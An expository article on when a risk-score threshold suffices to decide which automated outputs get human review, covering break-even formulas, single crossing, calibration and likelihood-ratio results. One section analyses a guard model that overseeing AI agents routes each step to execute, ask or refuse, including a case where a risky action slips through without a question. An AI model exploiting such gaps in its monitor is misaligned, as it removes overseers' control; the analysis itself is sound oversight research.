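# Cut-off rules for human review: when a risk score is enough to decide

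## The decision to review a query

In human review of automated output, a person checks what a machine has produced before anyone relies on it. This happens when software reads invoices, a website accepts edits from its users, or an algorithm grades medical images. Without review, every error stays in place, but checking everything would cancel much of the saving from automation. An organisation that checks only some of the output therefore needs a rule for choosing what to check.

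The usual rule is to send an output to a person when its estimated probability of being wrong passes a fixed threshold. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) sets out such a rule for the programming question-and-answer site. A model predicts the probability that reviewers will reject an edit. Edits at or above a threshold go to reviewers at once, and the rest stay in the regular queue, where the site may accept them automatically after a waiting period. The study treats thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60 as practical because they balance the reviewers' workload against the share of bad edits that get priority. Any threshold on any score involves this trade-off. Whether a threshold on a risk score is the right kind of rule is a separate question, which takes a little decision theory to answer.

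### The basic model

A *query* is one task or request that an automated system handles and that someone must decide whether to review. A *query-level policy* is a rule for deciding, query by query, whether a person reviews it. The *task risk* of a query, written r, is the true probability that its result will cause a loss if nobody reviews it. Nobody observes task risk directly, so the organisation uses a *risk score*, an observable number meant to estimate task risk or at least to rank queries by it. Examples are a model's stated confidence and the output of a second model trained on past errors. Under a *cut-off rule*, also called a threshold policy, a person reviews exactly those queries whose score exceeds a set number.

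Suppose that an error which gets through costs L and that a review costs c, in the same units. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong results that come up for review; this share is the *catch rate*. Without review, the expected loss on a query is rL. With review, an error survives with probability (1 − d)r, so the expected loss from errors falls to (1 − d)rL, and the organisation pays c whatever happens. The *value of review* is the expected loss without review, minus the expected loss with review, minus the cost of reviewing:

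v(r) = rL − (1 − d)rL − c = drL − c

Review pays when this is positive, which means when r is greater than c/(dL).

If L = 1,000, c = 20 and d = 0.8, the value of review is 800r − 20, so review is worthwhile when the task risk r is above 20/800, or 2.5%.

| Task risk | Expected loss without review | Expected loss from errors after review | Cost of review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 20 | −12 |
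| 2.5% | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 4% | 40 | 8 | 20 | +12 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 | +60 |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 20 | +220 |

The break-even point is low enough that a result 96% likely to be right still deserves a review here, because an error costs fifty times as much as a check. The formula can also show what costs would justify a given cut-off. With a catch rate of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.5 is correct only if an error costs two and a half times as much as a review. That may well be true of a poor edit on a website, where someone can undo the damage later, but it would be a strange assumption for a payment.

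In 1970 C. K. Chow did an early version of this calculation, working out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, at a fixed cost, instead of risking an error. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021), his rule is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely class is no higher than 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. In the running example c is 0.02, so Chow's rule would send every result with an error probability of 2% or more to review. The cut-off of 2.5% is higher because the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, and Chow's fixed cost doesn't account for mistakes made after the handover.

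*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a closer model, for software that extracts figures from financial documents. It assumes that a reviewed field has the same residual error probability, r_H, however doubtful the field was beforehand. If q is the probability that the unreviewed field is correct, review has the lower expected loss exactly when q < 1 − r_H − c/L. Like the catch-rate model, this gives a cut-off on risk, and setting r_H at 0.5% reproduces the 2.5% break-even point. At other levels of risk, the two models give different error probabilities after review. At a task risk of 30%, a catch rate of 0.8 leaves an error probability of 6%, while Lonkar's constant leaves 0.5%. Which model is more accurate depends on whether reviewers redo the work or look for mistakes in it.

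Lonkar concludes from the formula that no single confidence threshold suits fields that differ in how serious errors are, how much review costs and how effective reviewers are. The same holds for the basic model. If an error costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even risk drops to 0.25%. If it costs less than 25, no query is worth reviewing, because even when an error is certain, the review would save less than the 20 it costs.

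### Deciding each query alone

The calculation so far concerns one query, but an organisation handles thousands and wants the lowest total loss. It can achieve this by deciding on each query separately if two conditions hold. First, losses are *separable*, meaning that the total loss is the sum of the losses on single queries. Second, reviews are unlimited, meaning that the organisation can always add one more for a loss of c.

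Number the queries, and let x_i equal 1 if a person reviews query i and 0 if not. Write r_i for its task risk and v_i for its value of review. The expected total loss, including the cost of reviewing, is

Σ r_i L − Σ x_i v_i

The first sum is what the organisation would lose with no review, and no policy changes it, so the total is lowest when the second sum is as large as possible. Each x_i multiplies only its own v_i, so the best policy sets x_i to 1 where v_i is positive and to 0 where it is negative. If a query's value is exactly zero, either choice gives the same total. Reviewing a query when review costs more than it saves, or skipping one when review saves more than it costs, raises the expected total by the absolute value of v_i.

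For three queries with task risks of 1%, 4% and 30%, the expected loss is 350 with no review, 130 with review of all three, and 118 with review of only the second and third. Skipping the first review lowers the total because that review adds 20 to the expected loss and removes only 8.

The argument depends on separability. If an error on one query made an error on another more harmful, v_i would depend on whether someone had reviewed the other query, and the sum could no longer be split into independent terms, one for each query. Separability also fails when reviewers are scarce. *Queue & AI* (2026) models office work with AI drafts. In its model, each minute spent checking one draft delays the tasks waiting behind it, so a review causes more total delay when the queue is longer.

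Research on dividing work between people and algorithms uses the same decomposition. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the loss that would result if an algorithm handled every case. Giving some cases to people changes that loss by the sum, over those cases alone, of human error minus algorithmic error. The paper calls this difference for each case the triage score and uses it to rank cases. The test used photographs of the retina graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%; dividing the photographs between them brought it to roughly 3.5%. Full automation was not the best policy, even though the algorithm was better on average, because its errors were concentrated in a small set of images. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the images. Sorting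 accounts for only part of the improvement, because automating the easy images also freed doctors' time, which the study put into the remaining images.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) gives a general proof. It rewrites the average loss as the average, over inputs, of the expected loss on each input. For any fixed model, the best policy then gives an input to a human expert when the model's expected loss on it exceeds the human's by more than some threshold. A cap on the share of inputs that people can take determines this threshold, which is zero if there is no cap. Adding a price c for each review, as the basic model does, raises the threshold without a cap from zero to c.

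Okati and colleagues describe a threshold rule that applies to the model's loss minus the expert's loss, which is the value of review before subtracting the cost of reviewing. Their result therefore doesn't prove that risk cut-offs are optimal. If the model and the expert do equally badly on a query, the risk is high but the difference is zero. Okati and colleagues also show that the experts' loss has to be an average of their individual losses. With squared error, averaging the experts' answers first and then computing one loss leaves out their disagreement, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

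### Value of review and its stand-in

If losses are separable and reviews are unlimited, an organisation's best policy is to rank its queries by value of review and work down the list until that value reaches zero. This is true whatever the relation between risk and value. But few organisations know the value of review for each query. They have a risk score instead, and the open question is when they can use it in place of the value.

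In the basic model, a cut-off on risk is enough to decide which queries to review, because the value of review, drL − c, rises in a straight line with the task risk r. Ranking queries by risk therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the value of review. A small change to the model, such as letting the error cost L vary between queries, can make the two rankings differ. Suppose query A has a task risk of 10% and an error cost of 200, while query B has a task risk of 4% and an error cost of 1,000. With the same catch rate (80%) and cost of review (20) as before, the value of review is −4 for A and +12 for B. Only B is worth reviewing, but any cut-off on risk low enough to include B also includes A.

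Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measured a gap of this sort on answers from language models. They calculate the value of reviewing an answer by multiplying its estimated risk by how readily the available evidence allows a correction and by the severity of the error, then dividing by the cost of review. Ranking by risk alone is the special case in which the other factors are the same for every answer. Their benchmark has 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allows 144 reviews. The risk ranking left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and the value ranking left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. However, the evidence allowed someone to repair only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by the risk ranking, compared with about 102 of those selected by the value ranking. After those repairs, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected under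 the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking.

When Park and colleagues held a stronger risk score fixed and only multiplied it by the ease of correction, the exposed share fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, so a better estimate of risk does not explain the gain. This is evidence about a mechanism more than about practice, because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the ease of correction followed from the type of error, and no human reviewers took part. They do not claim that ranking by risk must fail. They also note that their score can be read as an expected gain only if risks are calibrated and losses are additive, which the benchmark does not establish for any real deployment.

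If costs and the catch rate are constant, risk can replace value in deciding whether to review a query. A cut-off rule also works under a weaker condition called *single crossing*, which means that if review has positive value at one score, it has positive value at every higher score.

### Ranking and calibration

Even where task risk would be a perfect basis for the decision, the organisation sees only a score. A score can be good in two ways, neither of which implies the other. It ranks well if queries with higher task risk get higher scores. It has good *calibration* if its values, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of losses, so that about 4% of queries with a score of 0.04 cause a loss.

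Suppose a score equals the square root of task risk. It is very poorly calibrated, since a query with a 1% chance of loss scores 0.10, but it ranks queries in exactly the same order as task risk. The break-even risk of 2.5% corresponds to a score of about 0.158, so a cut-off there reviews the same queries as a cut-off of 2.5% on task risk. Mistakenly applying the formula's 2.5% directly to this score would send every query with a task risk above 0.0625% to human review, and most reviews near the bottom of that range would lose almost all of the 20 they cost.

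Suppose that half of all queries have a task risk of 1% and half have a task risk of 7%, and that every query gets a score of 4%. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for separating the riskier queries from the others. Since the value of review at 4% is positive, the organisation reviews everything and gains an average of 12 per query. If the score distinguished the two groups, the organisation would review only the riskier half and gain 36 per reviewed query, an average of 18 across all queries.

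In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) formalize the point about ranking. They study systems that may decline to answer, under three different aims: the lowest total loss when declining also incurs a loss, the most answers subject to a limit on their average loss, and the lowest average loss subject to a minimum share of answers. For all three, an optimal rule is a threshold on the input's expected loss, r(x), sometimes with a random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold. They define a "proper uncertainty score" as any function s for which r(x) < r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′). Such a score may carry much less information than r(x), but using it instead, with the threshold adjusted to match, gives the same optimal rule.

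The quality of a cut-off rule depends on how well the score ranks queries, and calibration matters only for choosing the number. The rule doesn't need a full ranking, because the order of queries on the same side of the cut-off doesn't affect any decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give an example in which declining costs 0.2. Once the probability of the predicted class is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. The organisation has to know the score at which task risk passes 2.5%, and it can find that point from past outcomes without trusting the score as a probability anywhere else. Calibration over the whole range becomes useful when costs change. If the cost of an error falls from 1,000 to 500, the break-even risk rises to 5%, and with a calibrated score the new cut-off is 0.05.

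The score must also be calibrated for whatever is being reviewed, such as a whole document. Lonkar warns that a well-calibrated score for single tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, is not automatically a calibrated probability for the whole document.

Costs belong in the cut-off, not in the risk estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared the probabilities that four automated code reviewers gave under equal stated costs with those they gave under a stated cost of 10, applying the same high-cost threshold to both. For all four reviewers, the probabilities given under the high stated cost led to larger losses. Stating the cost may have changed the estimates themselves, so that the threshold no longer suited them. The equal-cost estimates did not produce a good approval policy either, since only 0% to 2.25% of candidates were approved. The comparison supports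 only the practice of estimating risk first, without reference to costs, and bringing in L, c and d afterwards.

### Assumptions of the basic model

The result on each query is either right or wrong, and each query gets either one review or none. Every error causes the same loss L, and every review has the same cost c. The catch rate d is the same at every level of risk, and reviewers never spoil a correct result, although Lonkar lists unnecessary changes to correct output among the outcomes that an evaluation should record. The organisation knows L, c and d, and it either knows task risk or has a score that ranks queries by it without error. Losses are separable, and reviewing one query yields no information about the others. Reviewer time is unlimited. The organisation cares only about expected loss, so it gives no extra weight to rare disasters. Introducing the cut-off does not change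 the queries, their risks, or the behaviour of the people who submit them, the reviewers or the automated system.

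## Why single crossing produces a cut-off

In the basic model, a cut-off works because the value of review rises in a straight line with risk. A cut-off can also work when that value varies much less regularly with risk, because the best decision on a query depends only on whether its value of review is above or below zero, and single crossing is a condition on that sign.

### The condition and the proof

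Write s for the risk score and v(s) for the expected value of reviewing a query with that score. The value of review is single crossing if it meets two requirements for every pair of scores s < s′:

- Weak part: if v(s) ≥ 0, then v(s′) ≥ 0.
- Strict part: if v(s) > 0, then v(s′) > 0.

Neither part implies the other. If the value is 5 at a low score and 0 at a high one, the weak part holds and the strict part fails. If the value is 0 at the low score and −5 at the high one, the strict part holds, because neither score has a positive value, but the weak part fails. The size of the value can otherwise vary freely. For example, a value that goes from −12 to −30 to 40 to 3 as the score rises satisfies both parts, even though it falls twice.

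With separable losses and unlimited reviews, the best policy is to review every query with a positive value and skip every query with a negative one. Let P be the set of scores with a positive value.

1. If P is empty, the best policy reviews nothing, which amounts to a cut-off above the highest score.
2. If P has a member, the strict part puts every higher score in P as well.
3. Let s* be the greatest lower bound of P, the largest number that no member of P lies below. No score under s* belongs to P.
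4. Take any score s above s*. Since s* is the greatest lower bound, s is too large to be one, so some member of P is smaller than s. By step 2, s belongs to P.

P therefore contains every score above s* and none below it, so P is an upper interval and reviewing exactly the scores in P is a cut-off rule. The score s* itself belongs to P only if the value jumps there or s* is the lowest possible score. When s* belongs to P, the rule is to review scores at or above s*.

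The proof does not depend on how many queries receive each score. Two organisations with the same v(s) have the same best cut-off even if one handles mostly safe queries and the other mostly risky ones, although the second will need far more reviewers.

The weak part matters for ties because the same steps, applied to the scores with v(s) ≥ 0, show that these also form an upper interval. An organisation can therefore review all the break-even queries or none of them and still follow a cut-off. An even weaker condition is enough for some cut-off to be optimal, namely that the value is never positive at one score and negative at a higher one. If it were, the best policy would review the lower score and skip the higher, which no cut-off can do. When the condition holds, the organisation can review every score that is at or above a score with a positive value. These scores form an upper interval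 that includes every score with a positive value and none with a negative value.

### Cut-offs that work at every review cost

Let b(s) be the *gross benefit* of review, meaning the expected loss that a review prevents before anyone subtracts its cost, so that v(s) = b(s) − c. Single crossing at one cost does not guarantee it at another. Suppose a system gives only three scores:

| Score | Gross benefit | Value if a review costs 20 | Value if a review costs 50 |
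|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | −10 | −40 |
| Medium | 60 | +40 | +10 |
| High | 40 | +20 | −10 |

If each review costs 20, the best policy reviews queries with medium and high scores, which is a cut-off rule. If each review costs 50, the best policy reviews only queries with medium scores, which is not a cut-off rule because it skips the high scores. With one query at each score, this policy gains 10. The best cut-off rule gains zero, by reviewing either nothing or both the medium and high scores.

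A cut-off is optimal at every review cost c if and only if the gross benefit b never falls as the score rises. If b never falls and b(s) exceeds c, then b also exceeds c at every higher score, so a cut-off is optimal whatever c is. If b does fall, then b(s) > b(s′) for some s < s′. At a cost halfway between these two benefits, the value of review is positive at s and negative at s′, so no cut-off is optimal.

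This statement needs two qualifications. First, queries must occur at both scores, because mishandling a score that no query receives does no harm. Second, the cost halfway between the two benefits might be negative if reviewers do more harm than good at some scores. If costs are restricted to zero or more, a fall in b matters only if it starts from a positive benefit.

Single crossing at the current review cost is therefore enough for an organisation whose cost is fixed. If the organisation expects the cost to change, it needs the stronger property, because otherwise a wage rise could change the shape of its best policy as well as the position of the cut-off.

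### Increasing differences and ordinal single crossing

Both properties come from the more general question of how the best choice responds when circumstances change. In 1978 the operations researcher Donald Topkis answered it for payoffs with *increasing differences*, where the gain from moving to a higher action never falls as some outside parameter rises. When the actions lie on a single scale, the best action never falls either. Here "review" is the higher action, "don't review" is the lower one, and the score is the parameter. The gain from moving up is b(s) − c, so increasing differences means that the gross benefit b(s) never falls as the score rises.

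In 1994 the economists Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon replaced this with a condition on signs. They proved that, for actions on a single scale, the best action never falls as the parameter rises, whichever actions are available, if and only if the payoff difference between every pair of actions is single crossing. With only two actions, this condition is the two-part definition above.

Their single crossing condition is *ordinal*: it depends only on which action is better at each score. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the payoffs preserves it, even a different rescaling at each score. Increasing differences depends on how much better one action is, so such a rescaling can destroy it. A change in the cost of review is not such a rescaling, because it changes only the payoff of reviewing, so single crossing could hold at a cost of 20 and fail at 50 in the three-score example. Increasing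 differences always implies single crossing. The result on review costs gives a converse: if single crossing holds under every uniform change in the cost of review, payoffs must have increasing differences wherever review has a positive benefit.

### Monotone risk in networks of language models

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies the stronger condition to a chain in which a small language model answers first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a larger model that requires more computation takes over. The larger model takes the reviewer's role, and because the score measures confidence rather than risk, low scores lead to escalation. The aim is to minimize expected computation while keeping the error rate within a limit.

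Their main theorems compare thresholds only with other thresholds. Raising the threshold always costs more, so the cheapest acceptable choice is the lowest threshold that satisfies the error limit. This doesn't establish that a threshold beats rules of other shapes, and an appendix takes up that question. It attaches a price λ to each error and allows any rule based on the confidence score. Write ε(β) for the small model's error rate at confidence β, m for the larger model's error rate and k for the extra cost of using the larger model. The best rule escalates when

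ε(β) − m > k/λ

The ratio k/λ has the same role as c/L in the basic model. To turn this inequality into a single cut-off, Charalampakos and colleagues assume *monotone risk*, meaning that the small model's error rate never rises as its confidence rises. The accepted answers then form an upper interval of confidence, by the same greatest-lower-bound argument as before. Assuming single crossing at only one value of λ would be less useful to them, because λ depends on the error limit and the operator may choose any limit.

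One of the paper's examples has a closed-form solution. Confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the small model's error rate at confidence β is 1 − β, and the larger model is never wrong. If the operator allows an overall error rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.8, and the small model passes 80% of the queries to the larger one. The small model's error rate at the threshold is 20%, so the 2% limit implies that one error is as bad as five escalations.

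Charalampakos and colleagues call monotone risk a mild assumption, and it is a natural one for a sensible confidence score. Their result also relies on treating m as a constant, because they take the larger model's errors to be independent of the small model's. If the larger model tends to get the same questions wrong as the small one, the benefit of escalating can fall at low confidence even though risk is monotone.

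In their experiments on a question-answering dataset, the threshold policy cut computing cost by 26.66% compared with always using the larger model, while average similarity to the correct answers fell from 0.65 to 0.64. On English-to-German translation, the larger model did much worse than the small one (0.32 against 0.62), and the policy kept the small model's answers. These results support thresholds as a cheap and workable rule. They are weaker evidence for monotone risk, since a threshold can save money even when error doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises. The assumption is easier to satisfy for classification, where the policy has a separate threshold for each predicted class, because error has to fall with confidence only within each class.

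### How the cut-off moves

In the basic model, the cut-off on task risk is c/(dL), so it is proportional to the cost of a review and inversely proportional to the catch rate and the cost of an error. Doubling the review cost from 20 to 40 raises the cut-off from 2.5% to 5%, and so does halving the catch rate. Doubling the cost of an error lowers it from 2.5% to 1.25%.

The cut-off moves in the same directions for any gross benefit that never falls as the score rises. A higher review cost can't lower the cut-off, because any benefit that exceeds the new cost also exceeds the old one. A change that raises the benefit at every score, such as a more careful reviewer or more expensive errors, can't raise the cut-off. A small increase Δ in the review cost moves the cut-off by about Δ/b′(s*), where b′(s*) is the slope of the benefit at the cut-off. In the basic model the slope is 800, so each extra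 unit of review cost adds 0.125 percentage points. Where the benefit is nearly flat, the same increase could move the cut-off a long way, and where the benefit jumps, it might not move the cut-off at all.

How much the cut-off falls as L rises also depends on how reviewers fail. In Lonkar's model the cut-off is r_H + c/L, where r_H is the constant probability of an error after review. With r_H at 0.5%, raising the error cost from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers Lonkar's cut-off from 2.5% to 0.7%, while the basic model's drops to 0.25%. Lonkar's cut-off never drops below r_H, however large L gets, because below that risk the reviewer would be more likely to leave an error than the machine.

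### Adding the option to block

So far the organisation could either allow a result to be used as it is or have someone review it. Often it can also block the result, so that nobody uses it. Suppose that allowing a result has an expected cost of 1,000r, reviewing it costs 20 + 200r, and blocking it costs 100 whatever the risk. The first two figures come from the basic model, where 200r is the expected cost of the errors that the reviewer misses.

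| Task risk | Allow | Review | Block | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 22 | 100 | Allow |
| 2.5% | 25 | 25 | 100 | Allow or review |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 100 | Review |
| 30% | 300 | 80 | 100 | Review |
| 40% | 400 | 100 | 100 | Review or block |
| 60% | 600 | 140 | 100 | Block |

Review is the best action only when the risk is between 2.5% and 40%. An organisation that reviewed everything above 2.5% would spend 140 on a query with a 60% risk when it could have blocked the result for 100.

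Allowing costs 800r − 20 more than reviewing, and reviewing costs 200r − 80 more than blocking. Both differences rise with the risk r, so Topkis's condition holds for the scale allow, review, block. As risk increases, the best action moves up that scale and never back down.

Single crossing fails for the narrower question of whether to review. The value of review is now its advantage over the better of the two alternatives. It rises from zero at a risk of 2.5% to 60 at 10%, where allowing and blocking cost the same, and then falls back to zero at 40%. The reviewed set is an interval whose ends respond differently to costs. If B is the cost of blocking, review is best between c/(dL) and (B − c)/((1 − d)L), provided the lower end is below the upper.

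| Cost of a review | Range of risk where review is best |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% to 40% |
| 40 | 5% to 30% |
| 60 | 7.5% to 20% |
| 80 | the single point 10% |

As the review cost c rises, the upper end of the range falls four times as fast as the lower end rises, and above a cost of 80 review is not worthwhile at any level of risk. More expensive errors lower both ends. If L doubles to 2,000 with c at 20, the range becomes 1.25% to 20%, so some queries that used to go to reviewers are now blocked. Better reviewers widen the range. With L at 1,000 and a catch rate of 0.9, it runs from about 2.2% to 80%. With a perfect reviewer, there would be no reason to block anything, because a review would always solve the problem for 20.

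### Chow's rule and two cut-offs on class probability

The same double cut-off appears, for a different reason, in systems that sort items into two classes. Chow's rule has a single cut-off on the probability of error, above which the system declines to decide. But a classifier usually reports p, the probability that an item belongs to one particular class, for instance that a payment is fraudulent. If p is below one half, the system answers "not fraud" and is wrong with probability p. If p is above one half, it answers "fraud" and is wrong with probability 1 − p. The probability of error is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p. With a review cost of c, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error and less than one half, Chow's condition for declining becomes

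min(p, 1 − p) ≥ c, which is the same as c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

The value of review is single crossing in the probability of error, but not in the class probability p, because it rises until p reaches one half and then declines. A single cut-off on error probability therefore selects the same items as a pair of cut-offs on p. When c is 0.02, for example, the system should send every item with p from 2% to 98% to human review. An organisation that finds it needs two cut-offs may be using a score that measures something other than risk.

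Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, develop this double threshold assuming calibrated class probabilities and a reviewer who is always right. Reviewing an item with class probability p then adds min(p, 1 − p) to the expected number of correct decisions, so a fixed number of reviews should go to the items with p closest to one half.

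The double threshold follows from counting all correct decisions, but not from maximising the expected number of true positives, as Muric and Minton do in their main optimisation. In their formula, an item above the lower threshold contributes p whether a person reviews it or the system accepts it automatically, so the upper threshold has no effect on the total. An organisation could maximise that total by calling every item positive and reviewing none. Deriving the double threshold requires an objective that also penalises false positives.

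Unequal error costs make the interval lopsided. Suppose that missing a fraud costs 1,000, stopping a good payment costs 100, and a perfect review costs 20. Review is better than automatic approval when 1,000p > 20, and better than automatic refusal when 100(1 − p) > 20, so it is the best action for p between 2% and 80%. Even the probability of error is now the wrong score. If the system approves a payment with p = 5%, the error probability is 5% and the expected loss is 50, which justifies a review. If it refuses a payment with p = 90%, the error probability is higher, at 10%, but the expected loss is only 10, which does not justify one. Ranking payments by the expected loss of the best automatic decision, the quantity that Franc and colleagues use, restores a single cut-off, at 20.

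Muric and Minton also consider F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly positive with the share of positive items that the system finds. They note that the decision threshold that maximises F1 is at or below one half, so the most useful reviews may no longer lie symmetrically around one half. A more serious problem for the argument here is that F1 is a ratio of totals, so losses measured by it are not separable.

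### An execute, ask or refuse router

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for overseeing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Before each step, a smaller guard model takes as input the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any stored notes on the user's preferences. It then selects one of three ordered actions for the agent, which are to execute the proposed action, ask the user or refuse.

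The guard gives a probability to each decision: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refuse is at least as probable as each of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and lets the action go ahead if q is at least τ, a number that the operator sets. If q is lower, it asks. Raising τ produces more questions and leaves every refusal unchanged. The operator can move the boundary between executing and asking without retraining the model, while the boundary with refusal stays fixed as a safety floor.

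Chen and colleagues trained the guard on cases from public benchmarks and on steps an agent took in working copies of business software, such as code hosting and health records. Two language models labelled each step. The researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. They tested the guard on 1,436 steps and compared it with other models that received the same information but had not been trained on the task.

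| Model | Accuracy | Share of harmful steps refused | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the guard's base model | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

These figures use τ = 0.68, which minimised the sum of the two ask-or-execute error rates on the test set. Choosing the threshold on the test set could have inflated the result, but it seems to have made little difference. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues chose τ = 0.65 on development data and got an accuracy of 91.1%. The comparison between models is less reliable. SAFETY SENTRY was trained on thousands of labels that followed the same written criteria as the test labels, which probably explains some of its lead. On an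 email service that Chen and colleagues held out of training, SAFETY SENTRY scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%, a gap of nine steps out of 198. On that service, SAFETY SENTRY asked unnecessarily in 16.5% of the cases that it should have executed.

The best τ varied with the service. By the same balancing criterion, it was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. On the full test set the balanced point was 0.68, which suggests that q overstates the case for executing. If q were a calibrated probability that executing is right, the balanced point would have been near 0.53, the share of "execute" among the steps labelled execute or ask. With a calibrated q, τ = 0.68 would suit an operator for whom a missed question is about 2.1 times as bad as a needless one. Because q does not appear to be calibrated, an operator should instead choose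 τ from the error rates it produces.

User preferences also affect the score. Chen and colleagues included notes from cautious users, who want to confirm irreversible steps, and from permissive ones, who have approved routine work in advance. On test pairs where adding a note changed the correct decision, the guard was right 88.4% of the time without the note and 87.0% with it, whereas GPT-5.5 dropped from 69.6% to 52.2%. The guard can therefore adapt to different users, but its score combines the chance of harm with one user's willingness to accept it.

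The routing rule also departs from the three-action model, where one risk estimate determines the whole order. Suppose the guard gives an action probabilities of 45% for execute, 15% for ask and 40% for refuse. Refuse is not the most probable decision, and q is 0.75, so at τ = 0.68 the action goes ahead. If another action gets 60% for execute, 35% for ask and 5% for refuse, q is about 0.63 and the rule selects ask. The first action runs without a question even though it is less likely to be safe to execute, because q leaves out the probability of refusal. This happens only when the guard gives substantial probability to both execute and refuse, which may be uncommon. An operator could catch such cases by comparing τ with p_E instead of q, but this would lead to more questions.

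## When the risk is only estimated

An organisation has to apply its cut-off to a score, not to the task's actual risk. Queries with the same score can have different risks, so the value of review at that score is an average over those risks. As the score rises, this average can change sign several times, even if the value of review changes sign only once as the actual risk rises.

Write v(r) for the value of reviewing a query with task risk r, and p(r | s) for the probability that a query with score s has risk r. This probability is the *posterior*, the belief about the risk once the score is known. The value of reviewing at score s is then

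V(s) = Σ v(r) p(r | s)

In the basic model, v(r) is the straight line drL − c, so V(s) is dL times the average risk at score s, minus c. A cut-off on the score is therefore optimal at every review cost exactly when average risk never falls as the score rises. If v(r) is not a straight line, two scores with the same average risk can have different values of review, so the score has to meet a stricter condition for a cut-off to be optimal.

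### The monotone likelihood ratio

In the 1950s the statistician Lehmann compared several ways of making precise the idea that large values of an unknown quantity go together with large observations. The version that matters most for cut-offs is the *monotone likelihood ratio*. A score has this property if, for every pair of risks r < r′, the ratio

p(s | r′) / p(s | r)

never falls as s rises. In other words, higher scores are always relatively more likely under higher risk.

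By Bayes' rule, the odds of r′ against r at a given score are the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by this ratio. A higher score therefore never lowers the odds of the higher risk in any pair, however common the two risks were to begin with.

Suppose a system answers each question five times, and the score counts how many of the five runs disagree with a reference answer. Each run disagrees with probability 0.6 if the result is harmful and 0.2 if it is harmless, independently of the other runs. A disagreement multiplies the odds of harm by 3 and an agreement halves them, so each one-point increase in the score multiplies the odds by 6. The likelihood ratio is therefore monotone in the score. *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) lists the binomial distribution, which describes such counts, among its examples,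 along with the normal and the Poisson.

Karlin and Rubin proved that under this property monotone rules are *essentially complete*. For any rule at all, some monotone rule has an expected loss that is no higher at any true risk. When the only actions are to review or not, a monotone rule is a cut-off, with a random choice at the cut-off itself if necessary. The argument for two actions has three steps:

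1. Take any rule, and let r₀ be the break-even risk. Choose the cut-off rule that reviews the same share of queries with risk r₀.
2. Subtract the original rule's probability of review from the cut-off rule's, score by score. The difference is zero or negative below the cut-off and zero or positive above it, so it changes sign at most once.
3. Average this difference over the scores that a query of risk r might receive. With a monotone likelihood ratio, averaging cannot add changes of sign or reverse their order. The average is zero at r₀, so it is at most zero for lower risks and at least zero for higher ones.

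The cut-off rule therefore reviews at least as many of the queries that deserve review, without reviewing more of the others. Suppose harmful results get scores 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and harmless ones with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The likelihood ratios are 0.2, 0.89 and 10. A rule that reviews scores 1 and 3 covers 60% of the harmful results and 55% of the harmless ones. A cut-off rule that reviews every 3, every 2 and a random tenth of the 1s also covers 55% of the harmless results, but it covers 91% of the harmful ones.

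This comparison doesn't use the share of queries that are harmful, so an organisation can rule out everything except cut-offs before it knows that share. It still needs the share to choose where to set the cut-off. *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* (1976) gives a stronger result for likelihood ratios that strictly rise. Under its conditions on the losses, for every rule that is not monotone, there is a monotone rule that is strictly better.

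Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, states the Karlin–Rubin theorem for hypothesis tests of whether a parameter lies above some boundary. When the theorem is applied to review, the boundary is a level of risk, and the organisation limits the share of queries it reviews at any risk up to that level. Among all rules within that limit, a cut-off on the score reviews the largest share of queries at every risk above the boundary. Fowlie also shows that the average likelihood above the boundary, divided by the average likelihood below it, never falls as the score rises, whatever weights are used in the two averages. If the boundary is the break-even risk, the probability that a query deserves review never falls as its score rises.

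Both results assume that the score summarises everything the organisation has observed about the risk. If the organisation also knows who sent the query, and that information predicts errors, a rule that uses both the score and the sender can outperform every cut-off based on the score alone.

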